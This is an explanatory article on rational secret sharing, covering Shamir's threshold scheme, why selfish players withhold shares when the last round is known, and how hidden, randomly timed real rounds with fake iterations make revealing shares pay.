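# Rational secret sharing with a random last round: how self-interested players come to reveal a shared secret

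## What is secret sharing, and why would self-interested players keep their shares to themselves?

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for splitting a piece of information, such as a password or a decryption key, among several people so that only a large enough group of them can recover it. Each person holds one share. In a t-out-of-n scheme, any t of the n shares are enough to recover the secret, and t−1 shares give no information about it. Cryptographers have had such schemes since 1979 and use them to protect keys against theft and loss, and as a component of protocols in which several parties compute something together without showing each other their inputs.

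A secret sharing scheme determines who can recover the secret, but not whether the people holding the shares will want to pool them. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) was the first paper to treat this as a problem in its own right. It considers players who each want to learn the secret and would prefer that the others did not. The ordinary way of recovering a secret fails with such players, because none of them gains by contributing a share. In the solution that researchers developed between 2004 and 2010, the players exchange shares repeatedly. All but one of the exchanges are fake, and the real one comes at a random point that no player can predict.

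### Shamir's scheme

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, each group of five needs its own lock, which none of them can open but each of the other six can. The cabinet needs 462 locks (the number of ways to pick five people out of eleven), and each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks.

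Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t−1. The dealer, who holds the secret and splits it, picks a random polynomial f of degree at most t−1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives player i the value f(i). Any t players can combine their points to find f and then compute the secret, f(0). All arithmetic is done modulo a prime larger than both the secret and the number of players n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime.

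Suppose two players need both of their shares to recover the secret 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The dealer draws a random slope from 0 to 10, gets 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Player 1 receives f(1) = 10, and player 2 receives f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Because a line changes by the same amount at every step, the players can recover the secret as f(0) = f(1) − (f(2) − f(1)) = 2·f(1) − f(2). This gives 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

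Player 1 can learn nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her 10 is the sum of the secret and the slope, so a secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, and a secret of 4 would mean a slope of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope. Player 2 can learn nothing from his share either, but only because the arithmetic is modulo 11. In ordinary whole numbers his share would be 13, the secret plus twice the slope, and he would know that the secret was odd. Modulo 11 his share is 2, which a secret of 4 with a slope of 10 would also have produced.

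The dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new slope. With 7 + 5x, the shares become 1 and 6. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong secret: 2·10 − 6 is 3 modulo 11, not 7. Shamir recommended changing the shares often so that a thief could not collect enough of them over time. The protocols for self-interested players rely on this property because they need new shares for every repetition.

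A dealer can also hand out more shares than recovery requires. The line 7 + 3x gives a third player f(3) = 16, or 5 modulo 11, and any two of the three players can find the 7. In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's academic society, counting the votes required all three trustees' parts of the decryption key. One trustee permanently lost his part, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. A two-out-of-three split would have survived the loss, but it would also have let any two trustees open the ballots without the third.

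Shamir recommended threshold schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". He saw that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, and proposed choosing t and n so that a large majority can act and a large minority can block. The group can then recover the secret even if up to n−t players are absent or obstructive, provided that t of the others pool their shares.

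### Players who are neither honest nor malicious

Cryptographers normally divide the participants in a protocol into honest ones, who follow it, and malicious ones, who may do anything. In Shamir's scheme, the honest players can recover the secret as long as there are at least t of them, whatever the malicious ones do. Halpern and Teague instead assume that every player has preferences over outcomes and follows the protocol if and only if doing so serves those preferences.

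Assuming that players are self-interested is different from the usual assumption in cryptography, and neither assumption is weaker than the other. Gordon and Katz (2006) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that a typical cryptographic protocol withstands arbitrary sabotage by some players but relies on others to obey it. A game-theoretic protocol doesn't rely on anyone's obedience, but it only has to withstand sabotage that benefits the saboteur. In *Pseudo-Equilibria*, Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) class "honest majority" as a behavioural assumption, which concerns the people running a protocol, rather than an assumption about the world, such as the hardness of some computation. They argue that a security proof that rests on a behavioural assumption does not show that selfish players will stick to the protocol.

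In Halpern and Teague's model, the dealer is honest and takes no part in the game. He signs every share by attaching a digital tag that only he can produce and anyone can check. Without the tag, a player could lie about her share instead of staying silent. If player 1 announced 4 instead of 10, player 2 would compute 2·4 − 2 = 6, which is the wrong secret, while player 1 would have the right one. With signatures, a player can only send the true share or send nothing.

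During reconstruction, the stage in which the players try to recover the secret, they broadcast simultaneously, each sending a message to everyone before seeing what the others send. Halpern and Teague call their timing assumptions critical, and Gordon and Katz explain that if players could see the others' messages first, each would wait and nobody would ever broadcast. Some shareholders may be absent. The number present, written t*, is at least t, and those present know who is there.

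Halpern and Teague assume that a player's payoff depends only on who ends up knowing the secret. Each player prefers any outcome in which she learns it to any in which she does not. Between outcomes that leave her with the same knowledge, she prefers the one in which fewer of the others learn it. For example, two firms might pay jointly for a geological survey and each hold one share of the key to it. Both would like to read the survey, but each could bid less for drilling rights if the other could not read it.

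Three numbers usually represent these preferences: U+ for learning the secret alone, U for learning it together with others, and U− for not learning it, with U+ > U > U−. The running example uses U+ = 3, U = 1 and U− = 0.

The shorthand is nearly exact for two players, but with more players it leaves out outcomes in which only some of the others learn the secret. Papers treat these outcomes differently. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, by Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, assigns U to every outcome in which the player and at least one other person learn the secret. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) instead defines U+ and U as the best and worst payoffs a player can have while learning the secret, so outcomes in which only some of the others learn it can have payoffs in between.

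The value U− also combines two outcomes, one where nobody learns the secret and one where only the other player does. Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, give the second outcome its own value, U−−. They write that all earlier work formally set U−− equal to U−, and they find this unsatisfactory because ignorance can be far worse when a rival is informed. Their criticism applies better to the three-number shorthand than to Halpern and Teague's own ranking, in which a player who learns nothing still strictly prefers that the others learn nothing either. The running example sets both U− and U−− to 0, except where the difference changes a result.

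Finally, players will join the exchange only if they expect to gain more from it than from guessing the secret. Fuchsbauer and colleagues value a blind guess among N equally likely secrets at (1/N)·U+ + (1 − 1/N)·U−, and assume that U is higher. With eleven possible secrets and the running payoffs, a guess is worth 3/11, or about 0.27, well below U = 1. If the secret were a single bit, a guess would be worth 1.5, and these players would do better to guess than to take part.

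### Equilibrium, dominance and deletion

A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will do in every situation that can arise. Write uᵢ for player i's expected payoff, σᵢ for her strategy and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, the concept that Nash introduced in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), if no single player gains by departing from it:

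uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ.

The inequality allows ties. A player may therefore be in equilibrium while doing something that brings her no benefit whatever and that she would drop at the slightest doubt about the others. To exclude such cases Halpern and Teague use weak dominance. Strategy τ weakly dominates strategy σ if it is never worse and sometimes better:

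uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σ, σ₋ᵢ) for all σ₋ᵢ, with strict inequality for at least one σ₋ᵢ.

Once every player has discarded her weakly dominated strategies, the game is smaller, and strategies that used to have a point may have lost it. Iterated deletion repeats the operation until nothing more goes. If Sᵢᵏ is the set of strategies left to player i after k rounds, and DOMᵢ(Sᵏ) is the set of those that another of her remaining strategies weakly dominates when everyone else also chooses from what is left, then

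Sᵢᵏ⁺¹ = Sᵢᵏ ∖ DOMᵢ(Sᵏ),

and a strategy survives if it belongs to Sᵢᵏ for every k. Halpern and Teague insist on removing all the dominated strategies in each round, because with partial removals the result can depend on which ones go first.

Katz illustrates the procedure with a small game in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 plays C′ | Player 2 plays D′ |
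|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 plays D | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

C and C′ form a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets 10. But D weakly dominates C, because it gives player 1 the same 10 against C′ and a better result against D′. Player 2 has no dominated strategy at first, since C′ is his better reply to C and D′ is his better reply to D. Once C is gone, C′ earns him 0 and D′ earns him 2, so C′ goes too, and the players end up with 2 each instead of 10. Katz uses the game partly as a warning. He finds it clear enough that a rational player never chooses a strictly dominated action, one that is worse whatever the others do, but he finds the case against weakly dominated actions less clear. Such doubts later led to stricter notions of equilibrium. In a single exchange of shares, though, weak dominance is already enough to keep players from revealing theirs.

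### One exchange, from one player's side

Take the two players with shares 10 and 2, and suppose that the protocol is simply for both to broadcast at once. Their payoffs are these:

| | Player 2 speaks | Player 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 speaks | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 stays silent | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 speaks, player 1 combines the 2 she hears with the 10 she already has and learns the secret, whether or not she speaks herself. Speaking would only lower her payoff from 3 to 1. If player 2 stays silent, player 1 learns nothing either way. Silence therefore weakly dominates speaking, and both players speaking is not a Nash equilibrium, since each would gain 2 by staying silent.

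With the payoffs in the table, one player speaking while the other listens is also a Nash equilibrium, because the speaker gets 0 whether or not she speaks. Deleting weakly dominated strategies removes this equilibrium and leaves only mutual silence. Setting U−− below U− does the same, because the speaker would then do worse than if she had kept quiet, and silence would strictly dominate. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

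The general case goes the same way, and the reason is easy to state. A player's own share is already in her hands, so announcing it cannot add to what she knows. It can only add to what the others know. How much it adds depends on how many of the others speak:

| Others who speak | If she stays silent | If she speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than t−2 | Nobody learns the secret | Nobody learns the secret |
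| Exactly t−2 | Nobody learns the secret | Those who stayed silent learn it; she and the other speakers do not |
| Exactly t−1 | She learns it, as do any others who stayed silent; the speakers do not | Everyone learns it |
| t or more | Everyone learns it | Everyone learns it |

When fewer than t−1 others speak, she cannot recover the secret, and speaking is at best pointless. If exactly t−2 others speak, her share brings the number of public shares to t−1, so each player who kept quiet can add a private share and recover the secret, while she still cannot. Gordon and Katz say that no one learns the secret whatever she does when fewer than t−1 others speak, but this case is an exception. When t or more others speak, everybody learns the secret whether or not she speaks.

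In the remaining case, exactly t−1 others speak. She then has t shares and knows the secret, while each of the t−1 speakers is one share short. They learn the secret only if she reveals her share, and she prefers that they don't. Since silence is better in this case and never worse in the others, it weakly dominates speaking for every t of at least 2.

How much this harms the protocol depends on how many players are present. Suppose exactly t are present and the protocol tells all of them to speak. A player who stays silent while the other t−1 speak learns the secret alone and gets 3 instead of 1, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to speak.

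If more than t players are present, everyone speaking is an equilibrium, because at least t others speak and one player's silence changes nothing. But this equilibrium is unstable. In the earlier two-out-of-three split with shares 10, 2 and 5, suppose that all three players are present and that learning the secret together with one other player has a payoff of 2, halfway between 1 and 3. Suppose also that each of the other two speaks with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays silent, through a change of heart or a broken connection. Exactly one of them speaks with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, and then silence earns the third player 2 instead of 1. On average, silence is worth about 0.02 more. The gain is small, but silence has no disadvantage to offset it, and the other two players can do the same calculation.

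This part of the argument depends on players caring how many others learn the secret. When t−1 players send their shares and more than t are present, a player who holds back learns the secret, but so do the others who held back. Gordon and Katz write that she alone learns it, which is true only when exactly t players are present. Halpern and Teague write that nobody who sent a share will learn it, which is true in both cases. If learning the secret along with anyone else is worth U, as in the simplification that Fuchsbauer and colleagues use, then speaking and staying silent give the same payoff in every row of the table when more than t players are present, and weak dominance doesn't rule out speaking. Spare shares protect the group against lost keys and obstructive members, but for players with Halpern and Teague's preferences they only turn a protocol that is not an equilibrium into one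 that depends on each player having perfect confidence in everyone else.

Universal silence is a Nash equilibrium for every t of at least 2, however many players are present, because a player who speaks alone still has only one share and cannot recover the secret. A prior agreement to speak would not change that, because promises don't alter the payoffs and, after a single exchange, there is no later stage at which the others could punish whoever broke the agreement. Halpern and Teague proved that adding later stages also fails whenever the players know in advance an upper limit on how long the protocol can last.

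## Why does cooperation collapse when the last round is known?

A second round seems to let one player reward or punish the other for what happened in the first, which a single exchange does not allow. Suppose the two players with shares 10 and 2 agree that player 1 will broadcast her 10 in round one, and that player 2 will broadcast his 2 in round two only if he has received the 10. If both keep the agreement, both learn the secret and each gets 1. If player 1 stays silent, player 2 does too, and both get 0. Player 1 therefore has a good reason to speak, as long as she expects player 2 to keep the agreement.

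Once player 1 has sent her share in round one, player 2 has both shares and knows the secret, so he has no reason to send his own in round two. Sending his share, 2, would cut his payoff from 3 to 1, and there is no third round in which she could punish him for withholding it. Player 1 can work this out beforehand. Since he will be silent in round two whatever she does, he can't use silence to punish her, so she gains nothing by sending her share in round one, and neither player ever sends one.

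### The two-round game in full

This way of reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. To apply it to every agreement the two players could make, one has to go through all their strategies. Repeating a share adds nothing, so each player has only five:

- **Early**: speak in round one.
- **Reply**: wait, and speak in round two only if the other player spoke in round one.
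- **Unprompted**: wait, and speak in round two only if the other player was silent in round one.
- **Late**: speak in round two in any case.
- **Never**: stay silent in both rounds.

In the agreement above, player 1 plays Early and player 2 plays Reply. The table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the mirror image.

| Player 1 plays | Against Early | Against Reply | Against Unprompted | Against Late | Against Never |
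|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Unprompted | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Never is at least as good as Reply, Unprompted and Late in every column, and better in at least one. The first step of deletion therefore removes all three strategies that involve speaking in round two. Early survives this step because Reply answers a player who speaks first, so Early earns 1 against it while every other strategy earns 0.

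After the first step, nobody answers, and each player has only Early and Never left. Against Early, Never earns 3 and Early earns 1. Against Never, both strategies earn 0. The second step therefore removes Early, so both players stay silent.

### Any known limit

In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, Kol and Naor describe how cooperation collapses in a protocol of at most b rounds. In round b, players no longer fear punishment, so they keep silent. That makes round b−1 in effect the last round, so they keep silent there too. The argument continues back to round one, however large b is. The same reasoning predicts that two people who repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times will always defect.

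The argument requires each player to know the limit, to know that the others know it, and so on for as many layers as there are rounds. With a limit of 1,000 rounds, a player stays silent in round one because she expects the others to be silent in round two. They are silent then because they expect silence in round three, and the same reasoning continues to the last round. This is why Halpern and Teague's result concerns protocols with a "commonly known" upper bound.

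However, cooperation can collapse even if the players don't know when the protocol will end, as long as they know a round it cannot go past. Suppose a protocol of random length nearly always finishes within 20 rounds but cannot go past round 1,000. Players who reached round 1,000 would know it was the last and would stay silent, so the induction can start there, however unlikely they are to get that far. In *Games For Exchanging Information*, Kol and Naor consider cutting off one of their random-length protocols at a point it passes with probability at most ε. A player could then gain at most 2ε by deviating, but Kol and Naor note that the protocol would still be vulnerable to backward induction. Even a protocol with no stated end can have such a limit if it relies on cryptography that can eventually be broken.

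### Halpern and Teague's theorem

The two-round table covers one small game. Theorem 3.1 in Halpern and Teague's paper covers all finite ones, under three conditions:

- **Payoffs.** As before, a player's payoff depends only on who learns the secret, and she would rather that fewer of the others did. Nothing is assumed about how she compares outcomes in which different rivals learn the secret, so a firm may mind one competitor reading the geological survey much more than another.
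- **The game.** It is finite, so there is a fixed limit on how long it can last. Shares are indivisible and signed, but the dealer may issue fresh ones during the game.
- **The solution.** The recommended strategies must form a Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Halpern and Teague call a game together with such strategies a practical mechanism.

Under these conditions, no practical mechanism lets even one player learn the secret.

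Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, dispute another of Halpern and Teague's claims, about two players, but agree that the result for protocols with a fixed limit holds. They also point out that only the impossibility result, and not Halpern and Teague's own working protocol, relies on players preferring that fewer others learn the secret.

### Why the proof is harder than it sounds

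The proof rules out speaking in the last round, then in the round before, and so on. In the two-round game, this works only because the first step leaves Never available to player 1 and Early available to player 2. The second step deletes player 1's Early because Never does better, but only against player 2's Early do the two strategies earn different amounts. If the first step had already removed Early for player 2, player 1's Early and Never would both have earned 0, and player 1's Early would have survived.

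The tie in that small game depends on the simplified payoffs. It would disappear under Halpern and Teague's preferences, since their players would rather nobody learned the secret than only the other player did. With more players, ties occur even under those preferences. In a three-out-of-three split, if a player sends her share and the others stay silent for good, nobody learns the secret, so she would have done no better by staying silent. Silence is strictly better only if another player sends a share in the same round, because the third player could then combine both shares with his own and recover the secret. In general, t−2 others must send their shares in the same round as she does. To delete speaking h rounds before the end, we must show that this behaviour by the others has survived all the earlier steps.

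The better alternative can also be deleted early, because silence is sometimes a mistake. Suppose again that all three shares are needed. Player 1 has all of them and knows that player 2 does too, but thinks player 3 may have only his own. She does best to make sure player 2 knows she has the secret, so that player 2 won't send anything to player 3. Iterated deletion removes strategies in which she doesn't do this, however far away the end of the game is. So a strategy that copies another one up to some round and is silent afterward may already have been deleted.

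Halpern and Teague describe showing that the relevant strategies survive as "surprisingly difficult". They do it with Proposition 3.1, which determines the step at which each deterministic strategy (one that involves no random choices) is deleted, if it ever is. For simplicity, they state it for a secret that the dealer splits only once. The proposition does not give a full answer for randomised strategies, but it is enough for the theorem. If the game lasts at most N rounds, no strategy that sends a share survives more than N steps of deletion.

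The proposition also shows how much the deletions depend on the game being finite. Many of them remove strategies that reveal something a certain number of rounds before the end. If the game has no end, there are no such strategies, and no deterministic strategy is deleted after the fourth step. With three or more players, some strategies that send shares are then never deleted.

### Joint computation and the exchange of secrets

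The same problem affects secure multiparty computation, in which players compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. For example, two millionaires might want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. In many such protocols, the players split their inputs into shares and compute with these until each player has a share of the result. They must then pool those shares, and a selfish player has the same reason to hold hers back as before.

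Halpern and Teague's Theorem 4.1 extends the impossibility to the computation of any function whose value isn't always the same. Payoffs now depend on which pieces of information each player ends up with, and a part of a secret, such as the first half of its digits, can count as a piece. The theorem assumes that:

- a player is never worse off when she knows more and the others know less;
- if a piece of information benefits one player, the others are worse off when he gets it;
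- whether a piece of information benefits a player does not depend on what the others know.

Under these assumptions, no finite practical mechanism lets any player learn the value of the function.

Counting partial information matters for the fair exchange of secrets, where two people each want the other's secret and neither wants to hand over theirs first. If the number of digits in the secrets is known, the theorem applies even when the two swap a few digits at a time so that neither is ever far ahead, because they know which swap is the last. Halpern and Teague wrote in 2004 that the standard protocols for joint computation all had a commonly known limit on their length, as did every protocol for fair exchange they could find. Those protocols were designed for a mixture of honest and malicious participants, and the limit is not a flaw in that setting, but it makes them unsuitable when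 every participant is selfish in the way the theorem assumes.

### What if iterated deletion is the wrong test?

The theorem is about protocols that survive iterated deletion, and there are reasons to doubt that rational players think this way. Kol and Naor cite Samuelson, who showed that iterated deletion is not equivalent to common knowledge that everyone avoids weakly dominated strategies. They also cite Stahl, according to whom iterated deletion requires players to treat a strategy deleted at an earlier step as infinitely less likely than one deleted later.

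The two-round game shows how demanding this is. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will play Reply with probability p, Early with probability q, and otherwise Never. Her expected payoff is p + q if she speaks early and 3q if she never speaks, so she should speak early if p is more than twice q. Deletion excludes this case because it removes Reply one step before Early, and so treats p as negligible compared with q. She may have no reason to think that player 2 is more likely to speak early than to reply, but she also has little reason to expect a reply, since replying would lower his payoff by 2.

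Halpern and Teague remark that their theorem fails for three other standard refinements of Nash equilibrium. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each strategy is still a best reply when the other players make mistakes with some tiny probability. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain an equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points the players would never reach by following those strategies. Sequential equilibrium extends this idea to players who are unsure where in the game they are, and specifies what they must believe.

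They don't give an example, but there is a simple one for the last two. In a single exchange where more than t players are present and all of them speak, no one has a later chance to change course, so this equilibrium is subgame perfect and sequential. Yet a player with slight doubts about the others would abandon it. Kol and Naor use this case to show that a protocol can remain an equilibrium after every history and still be unstable. Someone who rejects iterated deletion therefore needs a better replacement than subgame perfection.

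For two players, though, cooperation collapses even without deletion. Suppose that a protocol of at most b rounds always gives both players the secret, and that following it is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could start round b without the secret, the other could withhold the missing share in that round and get 3 instead of 1. So both must always know the secret by the end of round b−1. But then a player who is due to send the missing share in round b−1 can withhold it, and the other can't use round b to undo what she has learned. By the same argument, repeated for each earlier round, both players would have to know the secret before round one, which they don't.

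With three players, whether cooperation collapses depends on the game. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) studied when players can replace a trusted go-between by talking among themselves. They proved that for some three-player games, no protocol with a bounded number of rounds can do this, even if it only has to be a Nash equilibrium. They explain that the threat of punishment must stop working at some point in a bounded protocol. An earlier three-player construction by Ben-Porath, which took a bounded number of rounds, therefore cannot be correct in general. Other games don't have this problem. In a two-out-of-three split, for instance, all three players revealing their shares at once is a one-round Nash equilibrium.

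Abraham and colleagues report that a bounded protocol can always replace the go-between when there are four or more players and only one of them departs from the protocol. In secret sharing, one exchange can be enough. If four people hold shares of a two-out-of-four split and one of them sends a false share, the other three shares still lie on a single line, so everyone can identify the false one. This exchange is a Nash equilibrium, but it does not survive iterated deletion. So with four or more players, whether cooperation collapses when the last round is known depends largely on whether one accepts deletion or some other test that excludes fragile equilibria.

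A known last round is also less of a problem if a few players are honest. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-round protocol for a large group in which most players are selfish and a few follow instructions whatever their interests. If t shares are needed to recover the secret, the first t−1 players send theirs in round one and the rest send theirs in round two. If anyone in the first group holds back, the second group is supposed to stay silent. Suppose there are 100 players, 50 shares are needed, and each player has a 10% chance of being honest. The chance that none of the 51 players in the second group is honest is about 0.5%. A selfish player in the first group will almost certainly learn the secret if she sends her share, and will learn nothing if she holds back. Ong and colleagues prove that their protocol satisfies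 a version of trembling-hand equilibrium. Backward induction fails at its first step because honest players speak even in the last round.

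## How does a hidden, randomly timed last round make it pay to speak?

Backward induction starts from a round that everyone recognises as the last. Gordon and Katz avoid such a round by having the dealer issue new shares each round. Most sets of shares lead to a worthless value, one set leads to the secret, and the players find out which kind they have only after broadcasting them. A player who holds back her share may learn the secret alone, but she may also get a worthless value and lose the other players' cooperation for good. If the dealer makes the real set rare enough, she does better to broadcast her share.

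This works for two players as well as for larger groups. Abraham and colleagues also had a two-player solution in 2006, and Gordon and Katz report that Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos independently arrived at essentially the same technique.

### The protocol

When the players recover a value, they must be able to tell whether it is the secret. The dealer therefore takes the secret from a set of valid values that the players know, and uses the remaining values for the fakes. If the arithmetic is modulo 11 and the valid secrets are 0 to 7, the fakes can be 8, 9 or 10. If all eleven values could be secrets, the dealer would need a larger prime, such as 13, which leaves two values for the fakes.

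Each iteration goes as follows:

1. With probability β the dealer takes the real secret, and otherwise he takes an invalid value, which he chooses without regard to the secret. He splits it with a fresh random polynomial and sends each player one signed share.
2. All the players present broadcast their shares at the same time.
3. If the shares give a valid value, it is the secret. The players stop, and tell the dealer to stop too.
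4. If everyone has broadcast and the value is invalid, the players go on to the next iteration.
5. If a share is missing and the others do not give a valid value, all the players stay silent from then on.

After a breakdown, the dealer keeps issuing shares forever, because Gordon and Katz don't want to assume that he watches what the players send. They admit that this is a little unsatisfying. The players could tell him that someone has withheld a share, but none of them has a reason to, because as long as he continues, the others might still speak, and a silent player can listen.

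A more serious weakness is that the dealer must take part in every iteration, since he could then just announce the secret. Gordon and Katz also describe how the players can do the dealer's work themselves, but the incentives are easier to see with a dealer.

### A run with two iterations

Suppose again that two players need both of their shares to recover the secret 7. In the first iteration the dealer happens to share the invalid value 9, with a slope of 4. In the second he shares the real secret, with a slope of 5. The players recover the value as before, by doubling player 1's share and subtracting player 2's.

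| Iteration | Line | Player 1's share | Player 2's share | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fake) | 9 + 4x | 2 | 6 | 2·2 − 6 = −2, or 9 modulo 11: invalid |
| 2 (real) | 7 + 5x | 1 | 6 | 2·1 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11: the secret |

Player 2 would like to speak in the first iteration and withhold his share in the second. Then he would hear player 1's share of 1, compute the 7 and leave her without it. But he holds a 6 both times, so he can't tell from his share when to withhold it.

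The same is true of any other share he might receive. A single share gives no information about the value the dealer split, so a 6 comes up one time in eleven whether the iteration is real or fake. After seeing a 6, player 2 should still think the iteration is real with probability β. His shares from earlier iterations don't help him, because the dealer draws a new slope each time. In a t-out-of-n split, even t−1 players who compared their shares before broadcasting would learn nothing about whether the iteration is real.

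The players also learn nothing about the secret from the 9, since the dealer would have been just as likely to use it if the secret had been 0 or 5. They learn only that the first iteration was fake, and by then they have already broadcast their shares.

The dealer has to sign each share together with its iteration number. Otherwise player 1 could resend her old share, 2, in the second iteration. Player 2 would compute 2·2 − 6, get 9 and take the iteration for another fake, while player 1 used her new share to compute the secret, 7. Gordon and Katz mention this precaution for the version of their protocol without the dealer.

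### When withholding is a bad bet

Suppose that player 2 follows the protocol. If player 1 follows it too, the dealer will eventually share the real secret, both will learn it, and she will get U. If she withholds her share in the current iteration, her payoff depends on which kind it is. With probability β it is real, and she learns the secret alone and gets U+. With probability 1−β it is fake, player 2 never speaks again, and she gets U−. Following the protocol is therefore better if

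U > β·U+ + (1−β)·U−.

Solving for β gives

β < β* = (U − U−) / (U+ − U−).

The threshold β* is the distance from U− to U as a fraction of the distance from U− to U+. With the running payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, it is 1/3. Withholding gains player 1 2 in a real iteration and loses her 1 in a fake one, so fake iterations must be more than twice as likely as real ones to deter her. At β = 1/4, withholding yields 0.75 on average and following the protocol yields 1. Because U is always larger than U−, some positive β deters withholding for any payoffs, as long as the cheater has no other way of finding the secret.

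The calculation doesn't depend on how many fake iterations have already gone by. Suppose player 1 plans to cooperate in the first four iterations and withhold her share in the fifth. The protocol will probably end before then, and her plan will make no difference. The chance that it is still running is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and in that case she faces the same bad bet as at the start. The signatures prevent her from sending a false share, so she can cheat only by withholding, which leaves her worse off on average whenever she tries it. Gordon and Katz also prove that the protocol survives iterated deletion.

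The same inequality applies to larger groups when exactly t players are present, because one missing share then leaves all the others without the secret. When more than t are present, withholding is even less attractive. If all three players are present in a two-out-of-three split and one stays silent, the other two still recover the secret in a real iteration. Her silence gains her nothing then, and in a fake iteration it still ends the cooperation.

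The random last round removes the weakness of a single exchange with spare shares, where slight doubts about the others were enough to make silence the better choice. Suppose each of the other two players speaks with probability 0.99 in every iteration, and learning the secret with only one other player is worth 2. At β = 1/4, withholding in the first iteration is worth about 0.25, and following the protocol about 0.94. Still, a dealer who doesn't know how many players will turn up should choose β for the case of exactly t players.

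The protocol is an equilibrium only if each player expects the other to carry out the punishment and stay silent for good. In the two-player case, player 2 has no reason to break the silence alone, since player 1 would get his share and give nothing in return. But both players would do better if they agreed to start again. If player 1 could count on being forgiven once, withholding would be worth 0.25·3 + 0.75·1 = 1.5 to her, and she would do it.

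### A cheater who guesses

Gordon and Katz assume that a cheater who withholds in a fake iteration never learns the secret. She can still guess, though, and with eight possible secrets she has a one in eight chance of being right. Fuchsbauer and colleagues therefore replace U− in the inequality with the value of a blind guess. With the running payoffs, a guess among eight is worth 3/8, or 0.375, and the condition becomes

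1 > 3β + 0.375·(1−β),

which holds only if β is below 5/21, or about 0.238. A β of 1/4 is safe if the cheater cannot guess, but not if she can, because withholding is then worth about 1.03. A β of 1/5 is safe in both cases.

Equivalently, a cheater's total chance of ending up with the secret must stay below β*. With N equally likely secrets, that chance is β + (1−β)/N. At β = 1/4 and N = 8 it is about 0.344, just over the limit of 1/3.

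*Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* also accounts for the chance that a cheater sends a false message undetected. Its protocol uses tags that a player can forge with a small probability α, so a cheater succeeds with probability α + (1−α)·(β + (1−β)/N). If α were 0.01, the limit on β in the running example would fall from 0.238 to 0.230.

Secrets are often not equally likely. In analysing their own protocol, Kol and Naor replace 1/N with the probability of the most likely secret. If one of the eight secrets has a probability of 0.3, the limit on β falls to 1/21, or about 0.048. If it has a probability of 1/3 or more, no value of β works, because a player does at least as well by guessing that secret without taking part.

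The limit of 0.238 is somewhat cautious. Fuchsbauer and colleagues assume that the other player ends up with no answer or a wrong one, but a player whose partner has gone silent can also guess. If player 2 guesses at random, he is right one time in eight, and player 1 then gets 1 instead of 3. This makes cheating less rewarding and raises the limit to 3/11, or about 0.273, so a β of 1/4 would be safe. A dealer who can't be sure that the cheated player will guess should use the lower limit.

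The limit on β falls steeply as U+, the payoff for learning the secret alone, rises. With U+ = 100 and no guessing, β must be below 1/100. With eight equally likely secrets, a guess is worth 12.5 on average, while cooperation gives at most 1, so the players would rather guess than take part, whatever β is. The exchange is worth joining only if there are more than 100 equally likely secrets. With 1,000, a guess is worth 0.1, and β must be below 0.9/99.9, or 1/111. For a long cryptographic key, guessing makes practically no difference to the limit.

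### Why the chance should stay the same

The dealer can vary β from one iteration to the next. Let βₖ be the chance that iteration k is the real one, given that none of the earlier ones was. A player who has reached iteration k faces the same bet as before, with βₖ in place of β. So βₖ must stay below β* in every iteration that the players can reach. If it rises above β* even once, a player can cooperate until that iteration and then withhold her share.

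Picking the real iteration uniformly at random from ten violates this condition. Each fake iteration rules out one possibility and makes the remaining ones more likely. The chance that the current iteration is real is 1/10 in the first, 1/9 in the second, 1/3 in the eighth and 1/2 in the ninth. In the tenth, the players are certain that it is real.

Every rule with a fixed maximum has this problem, however high the maximum. If play reaches the last allowed iteration, that iteration is real with probability 1, which is above β* for any payoffs because U+ is larger than U. Suppose the dealer uses β = 1/4 but announces that iteration 20 will be real if none of the earlier ones was. The chance of reaching iteration 20 is 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%. A player who plans to withhold her share only in that iteration gains about 0.008 on average, which is very little.

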